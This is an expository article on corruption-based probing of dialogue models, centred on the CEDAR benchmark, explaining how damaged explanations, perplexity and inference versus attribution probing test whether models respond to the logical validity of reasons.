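# Corruption-based probing: testing whether text generators respond to the logical validity of the reasons behind their outputs

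## The question and the basic idea of the test

Corruption-based probing is a test for language models, the programs behind chatbots and other text generators. A tester gives a model a piece of text and a reason for it, then replaces the reason with a damaged version and compares the probability the model assigns to the text with each reason. If the model's output depends on the reason, damaging the reason should lower that probability. The best-known version is CEDAR, which *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation* (Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2021) introduced to test dialogue systems.

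In one of their examples, a speaker hears that there is a buyer for a house and answers "I'm so happy". A human listener easily understands the reply without either speaker having to explain that people who put a house on the market usually want to sell it and are usually pleased when they can.

A dialogue model can produce the same answer. It may do so because training gave it something that works like the listener's background knowledge, or because "I'm so happy" is a common thing to write after a sentence containing "found" and "buyer". The answer is the same in both cases, so reading it can't show whether the reason affected it. Corruption-based probing tries to find out by experiment.

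### How a language model assigns probability to a response

A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which a reasonable model gives "blue" or "clear" a high probability and "refrigerator" a very low one. P(w | h) is the probability of token w given the preceding text h.

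A response-generation model is a language model put to one particular use. Its input is the history H, meaning the turns of the dialogue so far, and its output is the response R, the next turn. If the response consists of the tokens r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, its probability is

P(R | H) = P(r₁ | H) × P(r₂ | H, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | H, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

If each word is one token, the model in the house example first assigns a probability to "I'm" given the history, then to "so" given the history and "I'm", then to "happy" given the history and "I'm so". Multiplying the three gives the probability of the whole answer. The formula is the chain rule of probability, which is exact.

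The same model can therefore both generate and score responses. To generate a response, the software picks one token at a time using these probabilities. To score a response, a tester supplies the finished text and reads off the probability of each token. Corruption-based probing relies on scoring, which lets the tester measure how probable "I'm so happy" is under any circumstances, whether or not the model would have generated it.

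The probability a model gives to a text that somebody actually wrote is the likelihood of that text under the model. Raw likelihoods are awkward to work with, since every extra token multiplies in another number below one and long texts end up with tiny values. Researchers therefore take the logarithm of each token's probability, average over the tokens and flip the sign. The result is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

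NLL = −(1/n) × [log P(r₁ | H) + … + log P(rₙ | H, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)]

A lower NLL means a more probable text. Perplexity, exp(NLL), is the same quantity on another scale. It can be read as the effective number of equally likely options the model chooses among at each step. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on the text "red red red red blue". A second model, which gives red 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each, has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same text, because it gives red a high probability and four of the five words are red.

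Jurafsky and Martin also warn that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. Corruption tests largely avoid this problem because they compare a model with itself, on the same response, under two different inputs.

### Two meanings of "probing"

The word "probing" more often refers to a different technique, which Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, before producing an output. The researcher records these and trains a separate program, called a classifier, to predict some property from them, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the classifier does well, the representations contain information about that property.

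The main limitation, Belinkov explains, is that researchers train the classifier separately from the model, so the classifier may find information that the model doesn't use in its predictions. For example, even if a classifier could detect, inside a dialogue model, whether the speaker wanted to sell the house, that would not show whether this information made the model more likely to output "I'm so happy".

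CEDAR is probing in a behavioural sense. The tester changes the input and observes the output probabilities, without using a second program or looking inside the model. This gives direct evidence about whether the model uses something, but doesn't show where in the network it is. Another limitation is that an output probability reflects everything about a text at once, including its grammar, topic, plausibility and how common its words are.

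In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared simple classifiers trained on the internal states of six open-weight models with the models' own probabilities. They trained the classifiers on ordinary sentences and copies in which they had inserted, deleted or shuffled tokens. The classifiers were generally better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The probabilities did better when both sentences were grammatical and only one was plausible. This is mildly encouraging for a test of reasons, because such a test is about plausibility. But grammar still affects the probabilities, and a test that damages sentences has to account for this.

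### The insensitivity principle

The method relies on the inference that if a change to the input destroys a certain kind of information and the output probabilities hardly move, the model was making little use of that information. This was the central premise of *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019), a study of dialogue models, and CEDAR adopted it from there.

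In an earlier study, *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) shuffled, dropped and replaced earlier words in the input of an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The model drew on about 200 tokens of context, but beyond the nearest 50, the order of the words made almost no difference to its predictions. To check whether the model was ignoring those distant words altogether, they replaced them with a random stretch of text from the training data, and the predictions got worse. The model was therefore using which words had occurred far back but largely disregarding their order.

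Sankar and colleagues applied the approach to conversation. They trained three kinds of model on undamaged dialogues: a plain LSTM, an LSTM with attention (a mechanism that lets the model look back at particular parts of the input) and a small transformer, the attention-based design that today's large language models use. They damaged the dialogue history only at test time, in ten ways. Five changed whole turns, for instance by reversing their order or keeping only the most recent one. The other five changed the words inside each turn, by shuffling them, reversing them, or deleting all nouns, all verbs or a random 30 per cent of words. The researchers then measured how much the perplexity of the correct, undamaged response rose.

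They ran this on four collections of dialogues. DailyDialog holds everyday conversations and Persona Chat holds small talk between crowd workers with assigned personalities. In MutualFriends two parties work out which friend they have in common, and the last collection, bAbI, consists of artificial restaurant bookings. Some of the results for DailyDialog:

| Model | Perplexity, history intact | Words shuffled | Words reversed | Nouns deleted | Turns shuffled | Last turn only |
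|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 32.90 | +3.37 | +3.10 | +1.06 | +3.35 | +1.70 |
| LSTM with attention | 29.65 | +2.82 | +3.29 | +2.22 | +2.54 | +4.76 |
| Transformer | 28.73 | +0.15 | +0.26 | +2.60 | +0.82 | +3.28 |

The transformer predicted the responses best and was least affected by word order. Shuffling the words in every earlier turn raised its perplexity on DailyDialog by 0.15 from 28.73, or about half of one per cent. The probability of a typical token in the correct response fell from roughly 3.48 per cent to 3.46 per cent. On Persona Chat, shuffling raised perplexity by only 0.01, from 40.78. The transformer did use the history, since deleting the nouns raised its perplexity on DailyDialog by 2.60 and removing all but the last turn raised it by 3.28. Sankar and colleagues suggest that it may have been treating the history as something like a bag of words, a collection of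 words whose order doesn't matter.

The LSTMs reacted more than the transformer. Across the forty combinations of dataset and damage, the LSTM with attention showed the largest rise 24 times and the transformer six times. But even the LSTM with attention sometimes gave the same output after the damage. In one DailyDialog conversation, a customer asks a shop assistant for a silk coat and the assistant points out where the coats are. The model's next line was "How much is it?", and scrambling the words of all three preceding turns did not change that line.

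### What the principle needs in order to hold

The inference works only if the corruption destroys the information in question, and shuffling may not do that for a strong model. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) found that GPT-4 handles text with scrambled letters within each word almost perfectly. If a model can reconstruct the original text, we can't tell from its unchanged output whether it uses that information.

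The information also has to be useful for the response. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined real conversations between people and recent models, and found that 36.4 per cent of the users' messages in multi-turn conversations were self-contained. Such messages can be answered well without the history, so a model that answers them equally well when the history is removed has not overlooked anything it needed. In the silk coat example, too, asking the price is sensible in a shop whatever the earlier turns contained.

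Large effects are harder to interpret than small ones. A model trained only on normal text may do badly on scrambled text simply because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of what information the scrambling removed. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledged this and called their measured losses upper bounds. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, dealt with it by training a new model on each kind of damaged context, so that the damage was familiar. They then measured the share of the extra context's benefit that was lost. Shuffling words within groups of three removed 14 per cent of that benefit for text soon after the damaged passage and 41 per cent for text further on. Shuffling all the words removed 41 and 84 per cent respectively. Shuffling within groups of three can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man", yet changes of this sort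 did surprisingly little harm to predictions of the nearer text.

A small rise in perplexity is therefore easier to interpret than a large one. If perplexity barely rises even though the input is both damaged and unfamiliar, the model is very unlikely to have relied on the information removed. A sharp rise could come from either the lost information or the unfamiliarity of the input.

The numbers from 2018 and 2019 should not be applied to current models. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) compared intact and scrambled context in ten collections of written and spoken text, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The benefit of correct word order shrank roughly in inverse proportion to distance, but it was still measurable close to 1,000 tokens back. In Khandelwal's LSTM, it had disappeared after about 50. The insensitivity to word order was therefore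 specific to certain models, and the principle that revealed it can also show that later models do better.

### From damaged histories to damaged reasons

The experiments on dialogue histories show whether a model uses earlier turns, but not whether it responds to the reason for a reply, because that reason is usually not in the history. In the house example, nobody says that the owner wanted to sell. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat common sense as a latent variable, something that influences the response without appearing in the text, and write it down as an explanation E. The tester then corrupts only the explanation, producing E', and leaves the history and the response unchanged.

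The other change is in the kind of damage. Shuffling a sentence destroys both its grammar and its meaning, so a rise in perplexity could come from either. Suppose the explanation for "I'm so happy" is "The speaker wanted to sell the house". Shuffling might turn it into "house the sell speaker to wanted the". Negating it gives "The speaker did not want to sell the house", which is grammatical but a poor reason for being happy about a buyer. Three of CEDAR's six types of corruption are logical corruptions like this negation, which stay close to normal English. The other three are complete corruptions, which also break the grammar.

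An explanation counts as "logical" here if people accept it as a good reason, even if the conclusion does not strictly follow. For example, wanting to sell a house is a good reason to be happy when a buyer turns up, although the seller may still be disappointed by the price.

A model that depends on the reason should give "I'm so happy" a lower probability after either the negated or the scrambled explanation than after the intact one. If only the scrambled version lowers the probability, the model is responding to broken English rather than to whether the speaker wanted to sell. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the dialogue models they tested failed to capture the logical link between explanation and response.

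## Collecting valid explanations and corrupting them

Each pair of explanations in CEDAR consists of a reason for the response that human judges have accepted and either a damaged copy of it or a rejected substitute. The scores are informative only if the accepted reason is good and its partner is bad, so how Zhou and colleagues built the pairs matters as much as how they scored them.

### Writing common sense as a sentence

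*Probing Causal Common Sense in Dialogue Response Generation* (Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the CEDAR paper, adds a variable CS to P(R | H) for the common sense that both speakers share, so the quantity of interest becomes P(R | H, CS). Speakers leave CS unstated, in line with the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of cooperative conversation that a speaker should give no more information than the occasion requires.

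The standard treatment of an unobserved variable in probability theory is to average over everything it might be:

P(R | H) = Σ P(c | H) × P(R | H, c)

Here c ranges over all the background beliefs that could lie behind the response. In the house dialogue, the speaker may want to sell, may need the money, or may be sick of showing strangers around, and nobody could list every possibility. CEDAR replaces the sum with a single belief written in English, the explanation E, and works with P(R | H, E). The first version of the paper acknowledges that different people would come up with different plausible explanations for the same response. The probability a model assigns to "I'm so happy" could depend on a belief that E leaves out.

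Every explanation has an antecedent, a connective and a consequent. In "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy", the connective is "causes", with the antecedent before it and the consequent after it. The other two connectives are "motivates" and "enables". Even before corruption, the explanations are stiff and not quite grammatical because of the data behind them.

### The GLUCOSE model

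Zhou and colleagues first asked crowd workers to write the explanations. After several rounds of pilot studies, the quality still varied too much, so they had a language model write them and used people only to check them.

CEDAR's explanations are modelled on those in *GLUCOSE*, an earlier project on children's stories. Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues (2020) paid 371 crowd workers to explain sentences from 4,881 five-sentence stories, chosen to suit readers aged five to eight. In one story, a boy called Gage is riding his bike when a car turns in front of him, and he turns sharply. The explanations of his turn include an event (a car turned in front of him), a motive (he wants safety), a location (he was close to a car) and a possession (he has a bike). A fifth heading, for any other attribute that made the turn possible, is empty here. GLUCOSE has five more headings for the effects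 of a sentence, which CEDAR does not use. The project collected about 670,000 annotations, half about a particular story and half general rules.

Workers filled in slots for a subject, a verb, an object and so on, and some slots had a fixed set of options. The verb in a motive had to be "feels", "wants" or "likes", and the verb in a possession had to be "possesses". Software then joined the slots into a sentence. One side of each sentence restates the sentence the worker was explaining, so in CEDAR the consequent repeats all or part of the response. Mostafazadeh and colleagues also merged "causes" and "enables" into one connective for events, because workers disagreed too often about which applied.

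They then trained a 770-million-parameter version of T5, a model that turns one text into another, on these annotations. Crowd workers rated its explanations of new stories from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (completely correct). GPT-2, a model of about the same size without this training, averaged between 0.6 and 1.2 depending on the heading. The trained T5 scored close to the human-written answers under many headings, and under "other attribute" both averaged 2.5 for statements about a particular story.

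Zhou and colleagues used this T5 as it was. They presented each dialogue as if it were a story, with the turns run together, asterisks around the response and the number of the heading in front. For the house dialogue, in which someone gives the good news to a homeowner called Casey, the five outputs were as follows, with stray verb endings removed and two of the consequents slightly shortened:

| Heading | Antecedent | Connective | Consequent |
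|---|---|---|---|
| Event | I found a buyer for the house | causes | I am so happy |
| Emotion | I want to make sure my house is sold | motivates | I hire an agent |
| Location | I am in a house | enables | I am so happy |
| Possession | I possess a house | enables | I am so happy |
| Attribute | I have an agent | enables | I knew that hiring an agent was a good idea |

The published paper presents the event, emotion and attribute explanations as examples that passed the human check. The event explanation still has a flaw. It uses "I" for both the person who found the buyer and Casey, who is happy about it, so it literally describes one person who found a buyer and was pleased. This is probably because the input to T5 did not mark who was speaking.

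T5 also had to produce an explanation under all five headings for every dialogue. The GLUCOSE workers could mark a heading as not applicable, and on average they filled in only 4.5 of the ten. Few remarks in a conversation relate to the speaker's location, so many of the location explanations were bound to be poor.

### Choosing the dialogues

The published version of CEDAR uses 1,200 dialogues, 300 from each of four collections, which gives 6,000 explanations. DailyDialog comes from websites for English learners. EmpatheticDialogues contains conversations that crowd workers wrote with a focus on empathy. MuTual draws on English listening exams for Chinese students and emphasises reasoning. The fourth collection is based on SocialIQA, a multiple-choice test of social common sense.

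The SocialIQA dialogues come from *Commonsense-Focused Dialogues for Response Generation* (2021), a related project with the same lead author. Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues gave crowd workers a short description of an event, such as someone getting a raise, and asked them to write a conversation about it between two friends, playing both parts. They also built the filter that CEDAR uses to pick dialogues that involve common sense. It keeps a dialogue if ConceptNet, a public database that stores everyday facts as links between concepts, directly links a word in one turn to a word in the next. For example, a dialogue passes if one speaker wants to find a doctor and the other asks whether a specialist would do, because ConceptNet lists a specialist as a type of doctor.

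This is a crude test of common sense. It matches the spelling of single words and ignores their meaning in context, as the project acknowledged. It kept 63 per cent of the DailyDialog training dialogues, 53 per cent of EmpatheticDialogues and 73 per cent of MuTual, but only about 11,000 of the 25,000 dialogues that workers wrote to bring out social common sense. The linked words can also be in any two neighbouring turns, so the link may not involve the response that CEDAR asks about.

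The filter does guarantee that some neighbouring turns contain associated words. This is awkward for CEDAR, because a model might be using word association instead of the reason.

### What the judges accepted

A valid explanation had to meet three criteria. It had to be relevant, meaning that it explained the response and not some other part of the conversation. "I possess a house enables I live in a house" is not relevant because Casey's reply isn't about living in a house. An explanation also had to be non-trivial, which ruled out copying an earlier turn as the cause. The third criterion was that it had to be plausible as a cause of the response. "I am in a house enables I am so happy" is not plausible because people are often in houses without being especially happy.

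Under the instructions in the first version of the paper, a relevant explanation would normally have a consequent that rephrased part of the response, and a plausible one should not need several steps of reasoning between antecedent and consequent. Judges first had to pass a test with four practice questions and four that counted. Half of the test was about plausibility, the hardest criterion to apply.

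The two versions of the paper report quite different pass rates:

| | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 400 | 1,200 |
| Explanations | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Judges per explanation | one, except for a sample of 100 | three, who had to agree |
| Relevant | 73% | 55% |
| Non-trivial | 92% | 73% |
| Plausible | 36% | 37% |
| Met all three criteria | 31% | 26% |

In the published version, 1,560 of the 6,000 explanations passed human verification, an average of 1.3 per dialogue. Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues describe the dataset on the project's web page, *CEDAR*, as 6,000 human-verified explanations, but that count includes the roughly three-quarters that humans rejected.

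The pass rate also varied by heading. It was 33 per cent for emotions, 31 per cent for events, 29 per cent for attributes, 24 per cent for possessions and 13 per cent for locations.

Requiring three judges to agree makes the 1,560 explanations that passed more trustworthy than the valid explanations in the first version. In that version, three judges rated a common sample of 100 explanations and all agreed on whether 73 of them were valid. If each judge had independently accepted 31 per cent at random, they would have agreed on about 36. So the judges applied fairly similar standards, but one judge's verdict on a single explanation was not very reliable.

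It is less clear who the judges were. The published paper describes three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and its ethics statement mentions paying such workers about $14 an hour. Yet its paragraph on results attributes the ratings to "three in-house annotators". Appendix B, which covers the qualification test, refers only to "workers", which does not settle the matter. The first version contains almost the same sentence about in-house annotators, where it fits because members of the project did the judging after three training sessions. Most likely, the phrase was left over from that version and crowd workers judged the 6,000. If project members did judge them, they would have known what the explanations were for, so their ratings would call for somewhat more caution.

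The non-trivial criterion is also harder to apply than it looks. The instructions told judges to reject an antecedent that copied a whole turn of the history. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a trivial explanation in which the antecedent is "I found a buyer for the house", exactly what the other speaker says to Casey, and the consequent is Casey's entire reply. Their main example of a valid explanation uses the same antecedent and differs only in shortening the consequent to "I am so happy". In the valid example, E adds only the word "causes" to what the dialogue already says.

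### Six ways to damage one sentence

The table below shows all six corruptions applied to the event explanation above. The first three are logical corruptions. The last three are complete corruptions, which Zhou and colleagues took from the tests Sankar and colleagues ran on dialogue histories.

| Corruption | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped | Antecedent and consequent trade places | I am so happy causes I found a buyer for the house |
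| Negated | The connective becomes negative | I found a buyer for the house does not cause I am so happy |
| Incorrect | A rejected explanation of the same response takes its place | I am in a house causes I am so happy |
| Shuffled | Words go into random order | buyer so found am causes I happy house I a the for |
| Dropped | 30 per cent of the words disappear at random | I found a the house causes am happy |
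| Reversed | Words run from last to first | happy so am I causes house the for buyer a found I |

The swapped, shuffled and reversed versions contain the same twelve words as the original, so a model that treated the explanation as a bag of words would give the response the same probability in all four cases. Negation adds words, dropping removes some, and the incorrect explanation uses different ones, so a change in probability after any of these could come from the change in vocabulary alone.

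The next table shows what each corruption keeps and destroys. "Grammar" means the grammar of the CEDAR template, since even the intact explanation is slightly odd English.

| Corruption | Vocabulary | Grammar | Topic | Causal direction | Polarity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | Identical | Kept | Kept | Reversed | Kept | Usually lower, sometimes unchanged |
| Negated | Negative words added | Kept | Kept | Link denied | Reversed | Usually lost |
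| Incorrect | Partly new | Kept | Mostly kept | Kept | Kept | Usually lost, but some rejects are plausible |
| Shuffled | Identical | Destroyed | Kept | Destroyed | Kept | No clear claim left |
| Dropped | About 70 per cent kept | Damaged | Mostly kept | Often recoverable | Usually kept | Often recoverable |
| Reversed | Identical | Destroyed | Kept | Recoverable by reading backwards | Kept | Recoverable by reading backwards |

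### Do the logical corruptions break the logic?

In the first version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues sampled 20 dialogues, showed a person each one with the valid explanation and with a corrupted one, and asked which made more sense. They did this in two formats, with the explanation either before or after the response. The person chose the valid explanation this often:

| Corruption | Explanation before the response | Explanation after the response |
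|---|---|---|
| Swapped | 80% | 75% |
| Negated | 95% | 100% |
| Incorrect | 100% | 95% |
| Shuffled, dropped or reversed | 100% | 100% |

Swapping stands out because in four or five cases out of 20, the person thought the explanation with cause and effect exchanged made more sense than the original. With such a small sample, a score of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent. The published paper reports higher human scores, from a sample of 5 per cent of the dialogues. Averaged over the three logical corruptions, these scores were 100 per cent on three of the collections and 90 per cent on MuTual. The paper gives no separate figure for swapping, but an average of 100 per cent means there were no mistakes on swapped explanations in those three collections. The two sets of human scores conflict, and neither sample is large enough to settle how often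 swapping fails.

The examples suggest that swapping sometimes fails to make an explanation invalid. It works for "I am so happy causes I found a buyer for the house", which is a poor explanation because being happy doesn't bring in a buyer. But the attribute explanation from the house dialogue, which also passed the human check, is at least as sensible after the swap. In the original, having an agent enables Casey to know that hiring one was a good idea. In the swapped version, knowing that hiring an agent was a good idea enables Casey to have one. People usually hire an agent after deciding that it is worth doing.

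Another example, from the first version, is "my friend is insecure causes I hope he changes". Swapping turns it into "I hope he changes causes my friend is insecure". A person whose friends keep hoping he will change might well become insecure. In everyday life, causes often run in both directions, especially in feelings and relationships.

A swap always moves the paraphrase of the response from the consequent to the antecedent, so the sentence no longer gives a reason for the response. Under CEDAR's own criteria, a swapped explanation is therefore irrelevant even when it is true. This defect is subtler than a false claim about the world.

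Negation worked better with the human reader, but it denies only the causal link. Someone who reads that finding a buyer "does not cause" the happiness still learns that there is a buyer and that the speaker is happy. CEDAR does not test negations that deny the fact itself, such as "I did not find a buyer for the house."

Merging "causes" and "enables" also means that some negated event explanations may be true. The annotation screen in the first version shows a dialogue about a zoo, with the explanation that hearing good things about the zoo "Causes/Enables" the listener's plan to visit. A judge could accept this because the news made the plan possible. The published examples, however, use only "causes" for events and negate it as "does not cause". If a friend's praise enabled the visit but did not cause it, the negated explanation is true. This is probably a minor source of error, since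 the person in the first version chose the valid explanation over the negated one in 39 of 40 comparisons. It is a separate question whether a competent reader should always prefer the valid explanation when predicting the response.

The incorrect explanations are the most mixed group. CEDAR pairs a valid explanation with one of the same response that the judges rated as incorrect, if there is one. But explanations could fail for any of three reasons, and only implausibility means that the stated cause is a bad one. "I possess a house enables I live in a house" is reasonable but doesn't explain Casey's reply. A trivial explanation may even name the right cause, repeating someone else's exact words.

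In the published version, 37 per cent of the 6,000 explanations were plausible according to all three judges, but only 26 per cent met every criterion. So about 660 explanations failed even though all three judges found them plausible, roughly 15 per cent of the 4,440 that did not pass. Others may have failed because a single judge objected. If CEDAR drew its incorrect explanations from everything outside the valid set, a fair number of them were decent reasons with some other fault, or reasons on which the judges disagreed.

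An incorrect explanation also always comes from a different heading than the valid one it is paired with, because T5 wrote one explanation per heading for each response. Location explanations make up about 10 per cent of the valid explanations but 24 per cent of the incorrect ones. The GLUCOSE menus also make some incorrect explanations awkward English. The first version's example is "I possess friendship causes I hope he changes", which few people would say. A model could tell the valid explanation from the incorrect one in many such pairs by their phrasing, without understanding causes.

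### What the complete corruptions leave behind

The complete corruptions all make the explanation unnatural, and the person in the first version never preferred one of them to the intact sentence. This doesn't show that the corruptions removed the logic, because a garbled sentence can look worse than an intact one even if the reader understands both.

Dropping words is the weakest of the three corruptions. For the sentence about the insecure friend, the first version gives "My friend insecure causes hope changes". The meaning is easy to recover because the missing words are only "is", "I" and "he". In the house example, the random draw removed "buyer", which damages the meaning much more. Another draw could have produced "found buyer for house causes I am happy". If four of the twelve words are dropped at random, "buyer" and "happy" both survive about 42 per cent of the time. Explanations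 corrupted this way therefore include both harmless and destructive cases, and an average over them hides the difference.

Reversal loses no information, though it looks more drastic, because anyone who notices the pattern can read the sentence from right to left. The reversed sentence also starts with "happy" and ends with the buyer, with "causes" in between, so a model that picked up only the rough order of the phrases would interpret it the same way as the swapped explanation. Shuffling is the only one of the six corruptions that reliably destroys causal direction. The twelve shuffled words could mean that the buyer causes the happiness or that the happiness causes the buyer, and a reader can choose between them only by already knowing which is more likely.

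The two categories thus overlap more than their names suggest. Some logical corruptions leave a sensible reason in place, and some complete corruptions leave the original reason readable. Because the categories differ cleanly in grammar, comparing their average scores is more informative about grammar than about logic.

### Fluent errors in FACT-E

Later work has tried to damage reasoning more precisely while keeping the text fluent. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) do this for chains of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes before an answer. They cut a chain after some step and have a language model rewrite everything after the cut to include one particular type of error. They prompt the model to start exactly where the earlier part ends, introduce the error naturally and finish with an answer if the original did.

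Sun and colleagues use five types of error, which they define separately for mathematics and for common sense. The table summarizes the common-sense definitions, and the illustrations apply them to the house dialogue.

| Type of error | Definition | Illustration | Nearest CEDAR corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation error | Changes one logical step | There is a buyer, so the house still needs a buyer | None |
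| Conceptual swap | Replaces a concept with a related one | I found a tenant for the house, so the sale can go ahead | Incorrect |
| Misgeneralization | Stretches a specific point into an invalid general rule | A buyer made Casey happy, so buyers make everyone happy | None |
| Reordered logic | Changes the order of steps or causes | Casey is happy, and this brought in a buyer | Swapped |
| Contradiction | Conflicts with an earlier fact or premise | There is a buyer, but nobody wants the house | Negated |

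These categories cover more kinds of faulty reasoning than CEDAR's three logical corruptions. They also avoid CEDAR's template, which puts the same telltale "does not" in every negated explanation. A contradiction, for example, can appear in ordinary prose.

However, the labels again depend on the quality of the text that the model produces, and Sun and colleagues describe no human check of the rewritten chains. Some of the intended errors may not be errors. Reordering two independent steps leaves an argument just as valid. A conceptual swap may be harmless if the new concept is close enough to the old one. For example, Casey might have been nearly as happy if someone had found a tenant for the house.

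Sun and colleagues' worked example shows that the error types can overlap. In a right triangle DEF with the right angle at E, side EF is 7 and the sine of angle D is 0.7. The correct chain divides 7 by 0.7 to get 10 for the hypotenuse DF, then uses the Pythagorean theorem to find that DE is √51. The corrupted chain also identifies DF as the hypotenuse, but then uses DE in its place and concludes that DE is 10. They call this an operation error, but it could equally be a conceptual swap, because one side replaces another, or a contradiction, because the chain has just identified a different side as the hypotenuse.

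CEDAR's swap only reorders the parts of a sentence, so any difference in scores must come from the order. FACT-E's rewritten continuations are more fluent, but they may also differ from the originals in wording, length and style. Having a model write both continuations keeps their styles similar, but in the experiments on noisy examples, the original chains came from a benchmark and only the corrupted ones came from the model. The final answer often changes too. In the triangle example it goes from √51 to 10, so a model that could already produce the correct answer could reject the corrupted chain without following any of its steps.

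## Scoring the response and scoring the explanation

A tester who has a valid explanation E and a damaged version E' can measure whether a model responds to the difference in two ways. Inference probing scores the response and tests whether P(R | H, E) is greater than P(R | H, E'). Attribution probing scores the explanation and tests whether P(E | H, R) is greater than P(E' | H, R). Zhou and colleagues used both.

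| | Text the model reads | Text the tester scores |
|---|---|---|
| Inference probing | The history, then one of the two explanations | The response |
| Attribution probing | The history, then the response, then an extra turn consisting of "Why?" | One of the two explanations |

In the house dialogue, inference probing puts "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy" between the good news and Casey's reply and measures the probability of the reply. Attribution probing adds "Why?" after the reply in the original dialogue and measures the probability of the explanation as the next turn. The tester then repeats the measurement with the damaged explanation.

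The first version of the CEDAR paper called the two settings "deductive reasoning" and "post-hoc rationalization". It compared inference probing to modus ponens, the rule of logic that derives Q from "P implies Q" and P. The explanation corresponds to "P implies Q", the history to P, and the response to Q.

This works fairly well for the event explanation, because the history does mention a buyer. It works less well for the motive, because nobody in the dialogue says that Casey wants to make sure the house sells, so the history doesn't supply P. "Causes" is also stronger than "implies". Saying that finding a buyer causes the happiness already asserts that the speaker is happy, so the explanation contains the conclusion.

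The comparison still shows what the corruptions do. Negating the explanation removes the link between P and Q, so the response no longer follows, though it could still be true. Swapping produces "Q implies P", and deriving Q from that and P is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Q can still be a reasonable guess, though. If rain makes the street wet and the street is wet, rain becomes more likely. A good predictor might also raise the probability of the response after a swapped explanation, but by less, so inference probing can only look for a difference in degree.

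### From token probabilities to a score

Both directions use the NLL, with natural logarithms. In inference probing, the average runs over the n tokens of the response, and the score is

NLL difference = NLL(R | H, E') − NLL(R | H, E)

For attribution probing, the explanation and the response trade places, and the average runs over the tokens of the explanation:

NLL difference = NLL(E' | H, R) − NLL(E | H, R)

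In both cases, a positive difference means the valid explanation did better. Pair accuracy is the fraction of pairs with a positive difference.

The next table shows an example of inference probing with invented probabilities. It compares the valid explanation with its negation, with each word of "I'm so happy" as one token.

| Token | Probability after the valid explanation | Probability after the negated explanation |
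|---|---|---|
| I'm | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| so | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| happy | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Whole response (product) | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| NLL | 0.94 | 1.17 |

The NLL difference is 0.23, so this pair counts as a success. The first token is more probable after the negated explanation, but the other two tokens outweigh it.

NLL differences are easier to interpret as likelihood ratios. The ratio between the two probabilities of the response is

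P(R | H, E) / P(R | H, E') = exp(n × NLL difference)

In the example, this is exp(3 × 0.231) = 2, meaning that the response is twice as probable after the valid explanation. The same NLL difference corresponds to a larger ratio for a longer response:

| NLL difference per token | 1 token | 3 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.12 | 12.2 | 148 |

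Suppose someone sees only a ten-token response from the model and has to guess which of two equally likely explanations the model had read. With a difference of 0.03 per token, the response would raise the probability of the valid explanation from 50 to 57 per cent, and with a difference of 0.25, to 92 per cent. A difference of 0.03 is therefore a weak but nonzero effect for a response of ordinary length.

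### One string or two

Inference probing scores the same response string twice, so comparing the scores cancels out the effect of how common its wording is. This applies to common phrases such as "I'm so happy" and to rare words or odd phrasing.

Attribution probing compares two different strings, so the score depends partly on properties of the strings themselves. Most language models will give "buyer so found am causes I happy house I a the for" a tiny probability after any dialogue, because it isn't grammatical English. The valid explanation will score higher even if the model doesn't connect the buyer with the happiness.

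Bayes' rule shows exactly how the two directions are related. For the valid explanation,

P(R | H, E) = P(E | H, R) × P(R | H) / P(E | H)

The same equation holds with E' in place of E. Dividing the first by the second removes P(R | H), which is the same in both:

P(R | H, E) / P(R | H, E') = [P(E | H, R) / P(E' | H, R)] × [P(E' | H) / P(E | H)]

The left side is the response ratio, which inference probing measures. The first bracket on the right is the explanation ratio, which attribution probing measures. The second bracket compares how probable the two explanations were before the response appeared. It has nothing to do with whether either of them explains the response. Rearranging gives

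explanation ratio = response ratio × P(E | H) / P(E' | H)

Some invented numbers show how far the last factor can distort attribution probing:

| Case | Response ratio | P(E given H) / P(E' given H) | Explanation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled explanation, model uses the reason | 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Shuffled explanation, model ignores the reason | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Negated explanation, model uses the reason | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

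Attribution probing can make a model appear to use a reason it ignores, or to ignore a reason it uses. In the first two cases, the valid explanation scores far higher whether or not the model uses the reason. In the third, the model does use the reason, but the valid explanation scores lower because the negated sentence was five times as probable to begin with.

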